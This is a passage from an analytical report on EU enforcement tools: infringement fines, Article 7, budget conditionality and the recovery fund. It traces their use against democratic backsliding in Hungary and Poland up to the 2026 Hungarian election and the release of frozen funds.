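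A reversal can therefore fail in the first court that hears a challenge to it. A judge who is unsure what EU law requires can ask the Court of Justice, which typically takes about a year and a half to answer. Since 1991, a state that breaks EU law may also have to compensate people harmed as a result.

This protection is weaker for directives, which are EU laws that set a goal and leave each state to write its own legislation to meet it ("transposition"). People can use an untransposed directive against the state, but not against another private party. The protection also depends on someone having enough reason to sue. An importer who has overpaid a duty does, but a weakened media regulator may harm each person too little for anyone to hire a lawyer.

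The judges must also be independent, a requirement the Court has strengthened in recent years. In 2018, in a case about Portuguese judges' pay, it held that states must protect the independence of any court that may rule on EU law. In 2021, in a case about Maltese judicial appointments, it held that a member may not change its laws in a way that reduces the protection of the rule of law. This is probably the nearest thing in EU law to a general ban on reversing reforms. If a government has already replaced its judges, the new ones are unlikely to enforce the ban against it, so the ban depends on enforcement from outside.

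### The infringement procedure

The infringement procedure is how the Commission takes a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. The Commission decides whether to start it, without a vote by the other governments. According to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which the state usually has two months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a "reasoned opinion", a formal request to comply, usually with another two months to respond. The Commission can go to the Court only after this step. A state that loses must correct the breach. If it does not, the Commission can bring a second case and ask for a fine. It can ask for a fine in the first case only if the state has not reported the national laws that transpose a directive.

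Around 95% of infringement cases end before the Commission refers them to the Court, according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). In 2025 the Commission opened 552 procedures, sent 71 cases to the Court and asked for fines in 20 of them, according to Bonini's *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures* (2026). Most of this work is routine, since almost 70% of the new cases in 2025 concerned directives that states had transposed late.

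Cases that states contest are slow. Procedures that closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth of them had lasted more than five. After a ruling against them, states take an average of 64 months to comply, compared with a target of 18, according to European Commission figures for the single market. A government that wants to strip a reform of its substance before the next election can expect to do so before it is made to comply, unless the Court orders it to suspend the new law while the case continues.

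The fines are small by the standards of a national budget. The Commission calculates the daily penalty it proposes as

daily penalty = €3,560 × seriousness × duration × n

Seriousness runs from 1 to 20 and duration from 1 to 3, while n reflects the size of the country's economy. The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets n at 0.31 for Hungary and 6.49 for Germany. The formula therefore gives at most about €66,000 a day (€24 million a year) for Hungary and about €1.4 million a day for Germany. The Court sets the final amount, which can be much higher when a state has ignored an earlier judgment. It has ordered both Hungary and Poland to pay €1 million a day, though over a year this is less than 0.2% of Hungary's national income.

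### Article 7

Under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, the harshest penalty, the other members can suspend some of a state's rights for a "serious and persistent breach" of the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. These rights can include the state's vote in the Council, where national ministers decide on EU laws.

The procedure has a preliminary stage, in which four-fifths of the Council can declare a clear risk of such a breach, with the European Parliament's consent. This declaration carries no penalty. Before any rights can be suspended, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that the breach exists, and Parliament must consent again. A large majority in the Council can then choose which rights to suspend. None of these steps has a deadline.

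The accused state cannot vote, but any other member state can veto the sanction. Two governments that are both undermining their courts can therefore protect each other indefinitely, and no state has lost its vote under Article 7. In the rule for reversals, S is very large and p is close to zero.

### Conditions on EU money

Since 2021, the EU has had two tools that do not require unanimity. One, Regulation 2020/2092, allows the Council to suspend or reduce payments from the EU budget when breaches of the rule of law threaten the proper management of the money. The Commission proposes the measure, and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. To block it, the accused government needs the support of several other member states, including some large ones.

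The regulation also sets deadlines. The state has one to three months to answer the first notice and another month to comment on the measures the Commission intends to propose. The Council should then decide within a month, or within three in exceptional circumstances. The first case, against Hungary, took less than eight months from notice to decision.

This faster procedure has a narrow scope. The Commission must show that the breach affects EU money, or seriously risks doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. Rigged public contracts and prosecutors who ignore fraud easily meet that test, but a government takeover of a television station usually would not. When Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, the Court upheld it in 2022, partly because it protects the budget and does not punish breaches of EU values as such.

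Suspending money can also hurt the wrong people. The regulation obliges a government to keep paying the towns, companies and charities it has promised EU funds. *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains that this gave little protection in Hungary because the Council suspended 55% of the funding for three programmes before they had begun, when nobody yet had a promise to enforce. CEPS also argues that recipients who lose nothing have no reason to put pressure on their government, a problem that better drafting cannot remove.

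The second tool was the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund of about €650 billion that the EU created in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each government wrote a plan with dated milestones, such as passing a law on judicial appointments, and the Council approved the plan by qualified majority. The government could then request payment up to twice a year, and the Commission had two months to check the relevant milestones. If the government had missed one, the Commission could withhold part of the payment and give it six months to fix the problem before cancelling that part.

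Under Regulation 2020/2092, payments continue unless a majority agrees to stop them. The recovery fund withheld payments until the Commission was satisfied, which made the threat of losing money much more credible. A government could also receive a new payment only if it had not reversed the measures behind its earlier milestones. But states had until the end of August 2026 to meet their milestones, and the last payments are due by the end of that year. After that, a government that abandons a reform in its plan has no further instalment to lose. The fund thus recreated the incentive of accession for five years, but it shared accession's main weakness, which is that the incentive ends once the reward has been given.

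The Commission wants stronger conditions in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Under its proposal, a state that did not correct a breach within a year would lose the suspended money for good, and the EU could spend it elsewhere. CEPS supports the idea but would allow two or three years in justified cases. It argues that the Commission may hesitate to start the procedure if a government cannot realistically finish the reforms in one year.

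### The compliance record

Compliance with most EU law did not deteriorate after accession, contrary to the prediction of the external incentives model. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that between 2008 and 2015 most new members received fewer reasoned opinions per year, on average, than most old ones, with Poland the main exception.

Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, compared the newcomers in each of the EU's four rounds of enlargement with the median older member over the following ten years. The countries that joined in 1973, in 1995 and in 2004–07 all complied with EU law better, as groups, than the older members. Only the southern round of the 1980s did worse. By their sixth year of membership, Greece, Spain and Portugal had more than twice as many infringements as the older members. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia, by contrast, were among the best performers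 in the whole EU.

The southern and eastern newcomers both had weak administrations and were poorer than the older members, so neither factor explains the gap in compliance between the two groups. Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute it to the conditions the eastern countries faced before entry. They had to adopt EU law in advance, and those that set up better offices for applying it complied better afterwards. The argument is plausible, but it rests on only three southern countries, and much else changed in Europe between the 1980s and 2004.

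More recent figures still show newer members doing better than older ones, though less clearly. On 1 December 2025, the countries that had joined since 2004 had an average of 22 open single market cases each, compared with 27 for the older members, according to the European Commission. Hungary, with 41, and Poland, with 38, had the third and fourth highest totals. These counts are not adjusted for country size, which makes the newer members look better because many of them are small.

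Sceptics suspected that the new members had adopted the rules only on paper. The Commission can count only the breaches it knows about, and it relies heavily on complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups to learn that officials are misapplying a law. These complainants may be less organised in the newer members. In 2008 Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib examined how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia dealt with EU rules on working time and equal treatment. They found that the rights were often written into law but not applied in workplaces, and placed the four countries, along with Ireland and Italy, in a "world of dead letters".

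Asya Zhelyazkova later compared how old and new members applied directives in practice, and did not find that the new ones were generally worse. The two findings are compatible because unused rights are a problem in older members as well as in Central and Eastern Europe. The problem therefore does not explain away the newcomers' good record, although matching the older members is a modest standard.

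### Why reform slowed but did not collapse

Infringement cases provide little information about the quality of a country's elections or the honesty of its officials. On these matters, Mungiu-Pippidi wrote in *Is East-Central Europe Backsliding?* (2007) that the EU's influence disappeared the day after accession "like a short-term anesthetic". Levitz and Pop-Eleches tested that view in *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), using yearly scores for democracy and governance in 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007.

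Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that the new members' progress on corruption and government effectiveness slowed significantly after accession, and that their political stability declined. But these countries, which they describe as "coasting along", were not sliding back. Once the comparison allowed for each country's history and earlier progress, the new members were still improving faster than post-communist countries outside the EU on political rights, elections, corruption and government effectiveness.

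They argue that other ties partly replaced the lost incentive. Countries that received more EU aid made faster progress on democracy and effective government, though not on corruption. Corruption fell faster in countries that traded more with the EU and whose citizens travelled abroad more. A July 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians suggested how travel might matter. Respondents with more experience of the West did not see their officials as more corrupt than other respondents did, but they were less satisfied with the government's efforts against corruption. Voters like these raise D, the political damage a government suffers at home when it abandons a reform.

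The evidence covers at most four years of membership and stops before the financial crisis and the 2010 election that returned Viktor Orbán to power in Hungary. It can explain why reform did not collapse at once, but it does not show whether aid and travel would restrain a government determined to dismantle the courts. There may also have been less to undo than people assumed. The effect of the EU's conditions before accession looked much weaker when Levitz and Pop-Eleches accounted for the EU's tendency to choose promising candidates.

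### Why market rules held better than democratic norms

Bulgaria and Romania complied with some EU rules much better than others. *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) reports that in November 2008 each had failed to transpose only 0.4% of single market directives, close to the best record in the EU, and that Romania had the fewest open single market cases of any member. The paper also describes the harsh reviews the Commission was giving both countries on corruption and the courts. General state weakness cannot fully explain why they neglected their commitments in those areas, since the same governments were keeping their single market commitments.

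Much of the difference lies in how many people must agree before a state suffers a penalty.

| Tool | Who must agree | What the state can lose |
|---|---|---|
| National courts | A judge | The benefit of the breach, and sometimes damages |
| Infringement procedure | The Commission, then the Court | Fines, usually after years |
| Article 7 | All other governments, and Parliament | Its vote in the Council |
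| Regulation 2020/2092 | The Commission and a qualified majority | Money from the EU budget |
| Recovery-fund milestones | The Commission, once the Council has approved the plan | Part of the next payment |

National courts and the infringement procedure cover most market rules. These rules are usually precise, companies have a reason to complain when a state breaks them, and ministers seldom lose office for complying. Before 2021, the main protection for democracy itself was Article 7, under which a breach is hard to define and a single government can block the penalty. A ruling party may also need its control of the courts or the media to stay in power, which makes G very large.

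Informal pressure can be enough when a government's survival is not at stake. In 2012 Romania's government broke constitutional rules while trying to remove an unpopular president, and largely backed down when the presidents of the Commission and the European Council objected. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier contrast this with Hungary and Poland, where the governments' hold on power depended much more on the practices the EU objected to.

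The Commission could use the infringement procedure against undemocratic measures only when they also broke a more ordinary EU rule. For example, it challenged Hungary's early retirement of judges as age discrimination. The Commission won, but the judges generally received compensation instead of getting their posts back. The Court's 2018 ruling on judicial independence has since made it easier to defend courts directly, but elections and the media still have less protection.

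The EU's enforcement tools explain why market rules held better than democratic norms, but not why compliance with market rules was so good. Fines are slow and modest, and they give states a weaker incentive than the prospect of membership did. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier admit that the strong record is a puzzle for their model. The laws and offices that countries had to create before entry probably explain part of it. Once a ministry has trained staff and businesses have adapted to a rule, few people gain from abolishing it.

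### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 although it doubted that their courts and anti-corruption bodies were ready. It could have delayed their entry by a year, but instead it created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. Under this mechanism, the Commission set both countries benchmarks for reforming the judiciary and fighting corruption, and set Bulgaria additional benchmarks for fighting organised crime. The Commission reported on progress twice a year at first and later usually once a year.

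The mechanism carried almost no penalties, as Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019) explain in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*. The safeguard clauses in the accession treaties applied for only three years. The one concrete penalty the Commission had mentioned was that other members might refuse to recognise Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and this never happened.

Bulgaria lost €520 million in EU funds in 2008, and researchers disagree about why. Levitz and Pop-Eleches regard the first cuts that summer as punishment for slow progress on corruption and organised crime, and think the cuts made later threats more credible. Sedelmeier and Lacatus reply that the Commission froze €300 million over suspected fraud, and that Bulgaria lost the other €220 million because the agencies distributing it had lost their accreditation. The EU can take such steps against any member.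 Sedelmeier and Lacatus's account fits the law better, but Bulgarians may still have linked the cuts to the slow progress on corruption and organised crime. In the July 2008 survey, 54% said that EU influence had grown since accession and 8% said that it had shrunk.

To measure what monitoring achieved, Sedelmeier and Lacatus coded 600 assessments of anti-corruption measures in the Commission's reports from 2007 to 2015, on a scale from no progress to full compliance. Romania scored consistently better than Bulgaria and reached a high level by 2015, while Bulgaria improved little. Sedelmeier and Lacatus attribute Romania's better scores to its National Anticorruption Directorate and similar bodies, which the monitoring helped to build and then made harder to dismantle. But the scores reflect how satisfied the Commission was, and the researchers found no clear evidence that corruption itself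 had fallen.

Romania's progress proved fragile. In early 2017 its government issued a night-time decree that decriminalised some abuse of office, then withdrew it within days, after huge protests. In 2018 the justice minister secured the dismissal of the Directorate's chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi. The Commission's next report, published after her dismissal, found that Romania had undone some of its earlier progress. In 2021 the Court of Justice strengthened the mechanism by ruling that the benchmarks were legally binding on Romania. This gave Romanian judges a basis for setting aside national laws that conflicted with the benchmarks.

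Some member states meanwhile refused to let Bulgaria and Romania into the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, until their monitoring reports improved. This gave the reports more weight, but Sedelmeier and Lacatus warn that linking the two was questionable and could make the monitoring mechanism lose the public respect on which its influence depended. The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, almost seventeen years after the two countries joined the EU, and they became full members of Schengen in January 2025.

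## Hungary and Poland: democratic backsliding inside the EU

Hungary and Poland joined the EU in 2004 with independent constitutional courts and competitive elections. Hungary in 2010 and Poland in 2015 then elected governments that set out to remove the checks on their own power. Political scientists use the term democratic backsliding when an elected government weakens courts, media, elections or other checks. Neither government wanted to leave the EU, and both countries drew heavily on its budget, so the EU had about as much leverage over them as it can have over any member.

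### Hungary from 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament. Two-thirds of the seats is enough to amend Hungary's constitution, so Orbán could make most of his next changes legally. Within months Fidesz gave itself the power to nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement and barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. Fidesz nominees also took over the media regulator. A new constitution came into force in January 2012, together with a lower retirement age for judges that forced out about a tenth of them.

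The Commission challenged only one of these measures against the courts, the retirement age. No EU law set the size of a constitutional court or said who should nominate its members, so the most important step led to no case or penalty. In March 2013 Fidesz amended the constitution again so that the Constitutional Court could review how parliament had passed an amendment but not what it contained. Spuller (2026), in *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang*, points out that Fidesz was acting against its own interests, since the next party to win two-thirds of the seats would face the same weakened court.

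Orbán also rewrote the election rules to favour the largest party, and in 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote. A 2017 law pushed most of the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, from Budapest to Vienna. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. That September, eight years after Fidesz had begun to change the Constitutional Court, the European Parliament started the Article 7 procedure, which can suspend a state's voting rights. The other governments held hearings for years but never voted even on the first stage.

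### Poland from 2015

Poland's dispute over its constitutional court began with Civic Platform, the party that later promised to repair the courts. In 2015 it expected to lose the coming election to its rival, Law and Justice (PiS). European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026) recounts that Civic Platform changed the law so that it could choose successors early for constitutional judges whose terms were about to end. It picked five, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament's term had begun.

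PiS won the election, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, refused to swear in any of the five judges Civic Platform had chosen. The new parliament elected five judges of its own. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that three of Civic Platform's choices were valid, so three PiS judges occupied seats that already had lawful holders. The government declined to publish rulings it disliked, and by the end of 2016 a judge acceptable to PiS was president of the Tribunal.

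PiS lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so political control of the Constitutional Tribunal mattered greatly to it. In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. A new Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court could punish judges, including for their rulings. In 2018 a lower retirement age threatened to remove more than a third of the Supreme Court's judges.

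The EU reacted faster to Poland than it had to Hungary. The Commission started the Article 7 procedure in December 2017, the first time any institution had used it, but Orbán promised to veto sanctions. The Court of Justice achieved more. In October 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend the retirement of Supreme Court judges while it considered the case, and by the end of the year the Polish parliament had let the judges return. The order came within four months of the retirement law taking effect, when the judges were still available and the government had not yet filled all their places.

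Poland resisted longer over the Disciplinary Chamber. In April 2020 the Court ordered it to stop the chamber's work on cases against judges, and in July 2021 it issued a broader order. When Poland still did not comply, the Court fined it €1 million a day from November 2021. The government would not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland's parliament replaced the chamber with a new one in July 2022, and the Court halved the fine in April 2023. The penalty ended that June with the final judgment, after reaching a total of roughly €550 million.

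| Government's step | EU response | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary fills its Constitutional Court, 2010–13 | Article 7 procedure, September 2018 | None |
| Hungary retires judges early, 2012 | Court judgment, November 2012 | Compensation to judges |
| Hungary drives out the Central European University, 2017–19 | Court judgment, October 2020 | None |
| Hungary takes the critical radio station Klubrádió off the air, 2021 | Court judgment, February 2026 | None before the 2026 election |
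| Hungary fails to protect EU money from corruption | Council decision, December 2022 | €6.3 billion suspended, about a third of it later lost |
| Poland takes over its Constitutional Tribunal, 2015–16 | Article 7 procedure, December 2017; Court judgment, December 2025 | None |
| Poland retires Supreme Court judges early, 2018 | Court order, October 2018 | None, since it reinstated them |
| Poland disciplines judges through a new chamber, 2018–22 | Court orders from April 2020; fines from November 2021 | About €550 million |

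The judgment on the Tribunal came a decade after the three disputed appointments. Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026) counts it as the fifth infringement ruling against Poland over the rule of law and predicts it will not end the crisis either.

### The turn to money

The fines were much smaller than the sums the EU could withhold. Poland's share of the recovery fund was initially about €35 billion, and the Commission refused to pay until Poland changed its rules on disciplining judges. In early 2023 the PiS government passed a bill meant to satisfy the Commission. President Duda sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal, where it stalled, and PiS went into that autumn's election without the money.

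In April 2022, less than a month after Orbán won his fourth election in a row, the Commission started the first case under the EU's new budget regulation. On 15 December the Council suspended €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary. The Commission had proposed €7.5 billion, but the governments reduced the amount in the same week that Hungary dropped its vetoes on a loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. The Council also barred new EU funding for the foundations to which Orbán had handed most of Hungary's universities.

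Two other instruments held back more money. Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones", mainly on judicial independence and corruption, before it could claim a regular payment from the recovery fund. The rules for cohesion funds, the EU's money for poorer regions, required respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, Verfassungsblog, 2026) puts the total originally withheld at about €36 billion. By April 2026, CEPS counted roughly €18 billion still withheld.

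The EU can carry suspended budget commitments forward for only two years, so Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and about the same again a year later. These losses reduced the €6.3 billion suspended in 2022 to €4.2 billion by 2026. Hungary's heaviest fine was for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum seekers and had little to do with the capture of its courts. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day. By the end of 2025 the daily part alone exceeded €500 million.

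### The €10.2 billion release

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had done enough for judicial independence to qualify for about €10.2 billion in cohesion funds. The next day Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, a decision he had threatened to veto. Many people concluded that the EU had bought his absence. The Commission insisted that it had "acted in full compliance with EU law" (De La Feld, 2024, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*). Parliament sued the Commission over the funds in March 2024.

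In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, proposed that the judges annul the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she reasoned that a state must meet every condition the Commission has set for a payment before it is paid, and that the new laws must be in force and work in practice. Ćapeta found that the Commission had released the money before some reforms had taken effect, had not properly examined appointments to the Constitutional Court, and had not explained why it was departing from its own conditions. But she rejected Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not given enough evidence.

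An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and in late May the judgment was still pending. Hungary had already received the money, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment 'absurd' as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*. If the Court annuls the decision, the government that replaced Orbán's would have to make any repayment.

The bargain may have been defensible as foreign policy, but Orbán learned from the release that he could veto something else instead of reforming. In the rule for reversals, this lowers p, the government's estimate of the chance that a penalty will follow and last. Verfassungsblog's *Three Readings of One Decision* (2026), however, doubts the common assumption that conditionality would work well if the EU could insulate it from political bargaining.

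### Why penalties did not stop the two governments

Delay probably mattered most. In 2011, a Hungarian minister had no reason to expect a penalty for filling the Constitutional Court, and twelve years passed between Orbán's return to power and the first suspension under the budget regulation. By then Fidesz had won three further elections under its own rules. The order on Poland's Supreme Court came quickly and worked without a fine. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of speed, because PiS already controlled the Tribunal and the nomination of judges, so it lost less by giving ground on one court than it would have two years earlier.

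Orbán also had allies in the EU. Fidesz, unlike PiS, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest party in the European Parliament, which has supplied every Commission president since 2004. The EPP suspended Fidesz only in 2019. The Commission took two years to start Article 7 proceedings against Poland, while Parliament took eight to start them against Hungary. Part of this gap arose because Fidesz could change the constitution, whereas PiS could not and violated it instead, which gave the Commission a much clearer case in Poland. The EU had also been watching Hungary for five years by the time PiS took office.

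In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), R. Daniel Kelemen argued that EU membership can help backsliding governments survive. European party families protect a member party that brings them seats in the European Parliament. EU funds pay for investment, and a government can steer the contracts to its supporters. Hungary's net receipts from the EU exceeded 4% of national income in some years of the 2010s. Free movement lets dissatisfied citizens leave, which removes critics from the electorate, and the money they send home supports the economy.

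Applied to the rule for reversals, Kelemen's argument implies that money that arrives whatever a government does adds nothing to the cost of a reversal. It raises G, the government's gain, because staying in power means controlling who gets the contracts. A partial freeze can leave that control intact. CEPS notes that Orbán's government kept full discretion over the EU money that still came in, and cites evidence that it used this discretion to discriminate against opponents, notably the city of Budapest.

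However, Latvia and Lithuania received comparable sums relative to their economies and did not backslide as Hungary did, so EU money does not explain why backsliding starts. Kelemen's claim better explains why it lasts. The defeats of PiS in 2023 and Fidesz in 2026 fit his claim, since both came after the EU had withheld money. But these are only two cases, and voters may have tired of the governments anyway after eight and sixteen years.

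Those voters had previously kept both parties in power, re-electing Fidesz in 2014, 2018 and 2022 and PiS in 2019. Orbán campaigned against Brussels, so D, the political damage at home, may at times have been negative. Many supporters probably also cared more about pensions and family allowances than about who sat on the courts. Hungarian elections were an imperfect measure of opinion, given the government's control of the media and the electoral rules. But EU pressure did not fully restore the courts in either country while the party that had captured them was still governing.

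### Did frozen funds influence the 2026 election?

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of Hungary's 199 parliamentary seats, and Orbán conceded defeat. Turnout was 79%, the highest since the return of democracy in 1990, according to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*. Magyar had belonged to the Fidesz elite until he broke with it publicly in early 2024.

Morijn and Scheppele write that EU conditionality influenced both the Polish and the Hungarian elections, but they offer no voter data. The frozen money was certainly part of the Hungarian campaign. Gaal (2026) reports in *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban* that Tisza promised to unlock it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is German and liberal, notes that the economy and healthcare, which both needed EU money, were central to Tisza's campaign.

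A rough calculation suggests the economic effect could have been noticeable. Hungary's national income is a little over €200 billion a year, so €18 billion spread over the period from December 2022 to the election comes to between 2% and 3% of it a year. This is an upper limit, since countries usually spend EU money years after it becomes available. The economy barely grew in Orbán's last three years, but Hungary also had inflation above 25% in early 2023, expensive energy and weak demand from Germany, so the stagnation cannot simply be attributed to the EU.

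The timing also counts against a direct effect. In the European elections of June 2024, a year and a half after the suspension, Fidesz still came first with about 45% of the vote. Tisza, in its first campaign, won 30%. The biggest change since the 2022 election was that Hungary now had a credible challenger, who had risen after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case. The suspension may have helped him much as exclusion from membership talks helped Slovakia's opposition in 1998, by letting him promise a concrete benefit that the incumbent could not deliver, though it also allowed Orbán to blame the EU.

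Better evidence would come from surveys that followed the same voters over several years, or from comparing districts that lost different amounts of EU money. The district comparison would need care, because Budapest was losing funds and was already hostile to Fidesz. For now, it is reasonable to believe the freeze helped Tisza, but there is no good basis for saying it decided the result.

### Poland after the money came back

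Poland's opposition won the election of October 2023, and Donald Tusk, the leader of Civic Platform, became prime minister that December. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for €137 billion in EU funds. Tusk's government had presented a plan to repair the courts, but parliament had not yet passed the laws needed to carry it out.

Most of the Tusk government's judicial reforms never took effect. A Polish president can veto bills, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths of parliamentary votes needed to override him. President Andrzej Duda also sent bills to the Constitutional Tribunal, including ones that would have overhauled the Tribunal itself. Karol Nawrocki, the PiS-backed candidate who succeeded him in August 2025, has continued to block judicial reform. Morijn and Scheppele conclude that the EU gave up its leverage "with nothing to show for it".

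Tusk's government then tried to work around the Tribunal. I-CONnect's *The Rise of Illiberal Militant Constitutionalism* describes how the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments and left vacancies open, planning to fill them together around mid-2026 to create a new majority. PiS had also refused to publish Tribunal rulings in 2016. Tusk's government argues that the Tribunal was no longer a lawful court, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed that it was not independent. Poland's Supreme Court, where many judges owe their posts to the disputed nomination system, ruled that two successive justice ministers under Tusk had unlawfully removed three disciplinary officials, according to the University of Wisconsin Law School.

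In spring 2026 Poland's parliament elected six constitutional judges, but President Nawrocki refused to swear in four of them. The four took their oaths in parliament instead, before a notary. On 9 April all six entered the Tribunal, but its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former member of the PiS government, refused to accept the four (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges amid standoff*, 2026). In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to let them take their seats. The Tribunal replied that the court had no authority to do so, and then ruled that Nawrocki could refuse to swear in new judges (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges*, 2026). In late July the four had still not been allowed to take their seats, and a newly sworn-in judge began a boycott in protest (Notes from Poland,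 *Newly sworn-in judge of Poland's constitutional court stages boycott over blocked colleagues*, 2026).

The dispute escalated on 30 October, when Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, who claimed to be the Tribunal's acting president, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Meduza reported that police cordoned off the building (*Poland's constitutional court chief suspended amid escalating judicial standoff*, 2026), and Jones reported that Nawrocki turned back his flight to Senegal (*Polish president turns back Senegal flight as top court judge suspended*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, the Tribunal's official account replied that someone had taken over its website and that Święczkowski was still president (*Poland's Constitutional Tribunal Faces Rival Leadership Claims Over Suspension Orders*, 2026).

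Lawyers were still arguing about the suspension in mid-November. Scheppele and her co-authors defend it as lawful under European and Polish law and as a necessary step towards a functioning court, while opponents call it a coup. Jerzy Kwaśniewski, who heads the conservative legal institute Ordo Iuris, had already accused the Commission of double standards. In *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, he contrasts its pursuit of PiS with its silence about Tusk's methods. The early release of funds gives his complaint some force, even for people who think PiS did far more damage to the courts.

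### Hungary gets its money back

The new Hungarian government started from a stronger position. Magyar took office on 9 May with enough seats in parliament to amend the constitution, and the 2013 change prevented the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of amendments.

It also inherited a judgment against Hungary. On 21 April, nine days after the election, the EU's Court ruled in Case C-769/22 that a 2021 Hungarian law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender people to minors broke EU rules on services and data protection, as well as the Charter. For the first time, the Court also found a breach of Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists the EU's founding values, such as equality and respect for human rights. The Commission can therefore take a state to court over those values without the unanimity that made Article 7 useless, but the Court limited this to breaches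 that are "manifest and particularly serious". Because the Hungarian law also broke ordinary EU rules, the judgment leaves open whether the Commission could win a case based on Article 2 alone.

On 29 May Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement on €16.4 billion in EU funds. In *Magyar Unlocks Billions Ahead of Reforms*, Soltész (2026) breaks this down into €10 billion from the recovery fund, €4.2 billion of the money suspended in 2022, and €2.2 billion tied to academic freedom. The total equals about 13% of Hungary's annual state budget. The agreement set conditions but did not itself release any money. In *EU and Hungary Strike Agreement* (2026), Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls it "a promise, not a suitcase full of cash". Hungary had until 31 August to meet the recovery fund's conditions, including all 27 super milestones.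 The Commission dropped pension and tax changes from the conditions because Hungary could not have made them in time.

On 10 July the Commission confirmed Hungary's entry to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. Three days later parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee, and restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction. The amendment also brought back an age limit of 70 for the court's judges, which removed four of them from 1 September. This was uncomfortably close to what Fidesz did in 2012, although Fidesz had lowered the limit for ordinary judges to 62, while Tisza was reviving an older rule.

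In October the Council ended the 2022 measures, which freed the €4.2 billion and restored access to the EU's student exchange and research programmes, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). On 20 November the Commission partially approved the €10 billion recovery payment. It found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets, missing only an interim report on how well certain tax rules work, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). Hungary should receive most of the money by 31 December, according to Vajdaság MA's *Közel tízmilliárd eurónyi uniós forrást hagyott jóvá az Európai Bizottság Magyarországnak* (2026).

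### Should the EU have waited longer?

Morijn and Scheppele had warned in May against repeating what happened in Poland. They wanted the EU to pay only when reforms were law and officials were applying them, and to postpone the August deadline to allow time for this. Their argument is partly tactical. If the EU withholds the money until the president signs a bill and the Constitutional Court upholds it, voters will blame the president and the court for the delay, and a reforming government can use that anger against them. Maurice (2026), in *Hungary after Orbán?*, had proposed before the election that the EU release the money in phases.

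The argument depends on veto players caring about the blame, and Poland's record gives little reason to think they do. In 2023, months before an election, Duda sent his own party's bill to the Tribunal although billions in recovery money depended on it. He was unlikely to be more cooperative with Tusk. Withholding the €137 billion for longer would also have punished a government that wanted the reforms, and might have helped PiS return to power. But the EU could have withheld part of the money at little risk, and would still have had something to offer when Nawrocki took office.

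Hungary did not test the tactic, because Magyar's majority could remove the president. Hungary and Poland differed in when the EU paid and in what the new government could pass, so Hungary's faster progress does not prove that waiting works. Comparing Hungary before and after its change of government is more useful. In 2023 the Commission accepted reforms from a government that did not want them, and the courts changed little. The new government wanted the reforms and changed the constitution within ten weeks of taking office in 2026.

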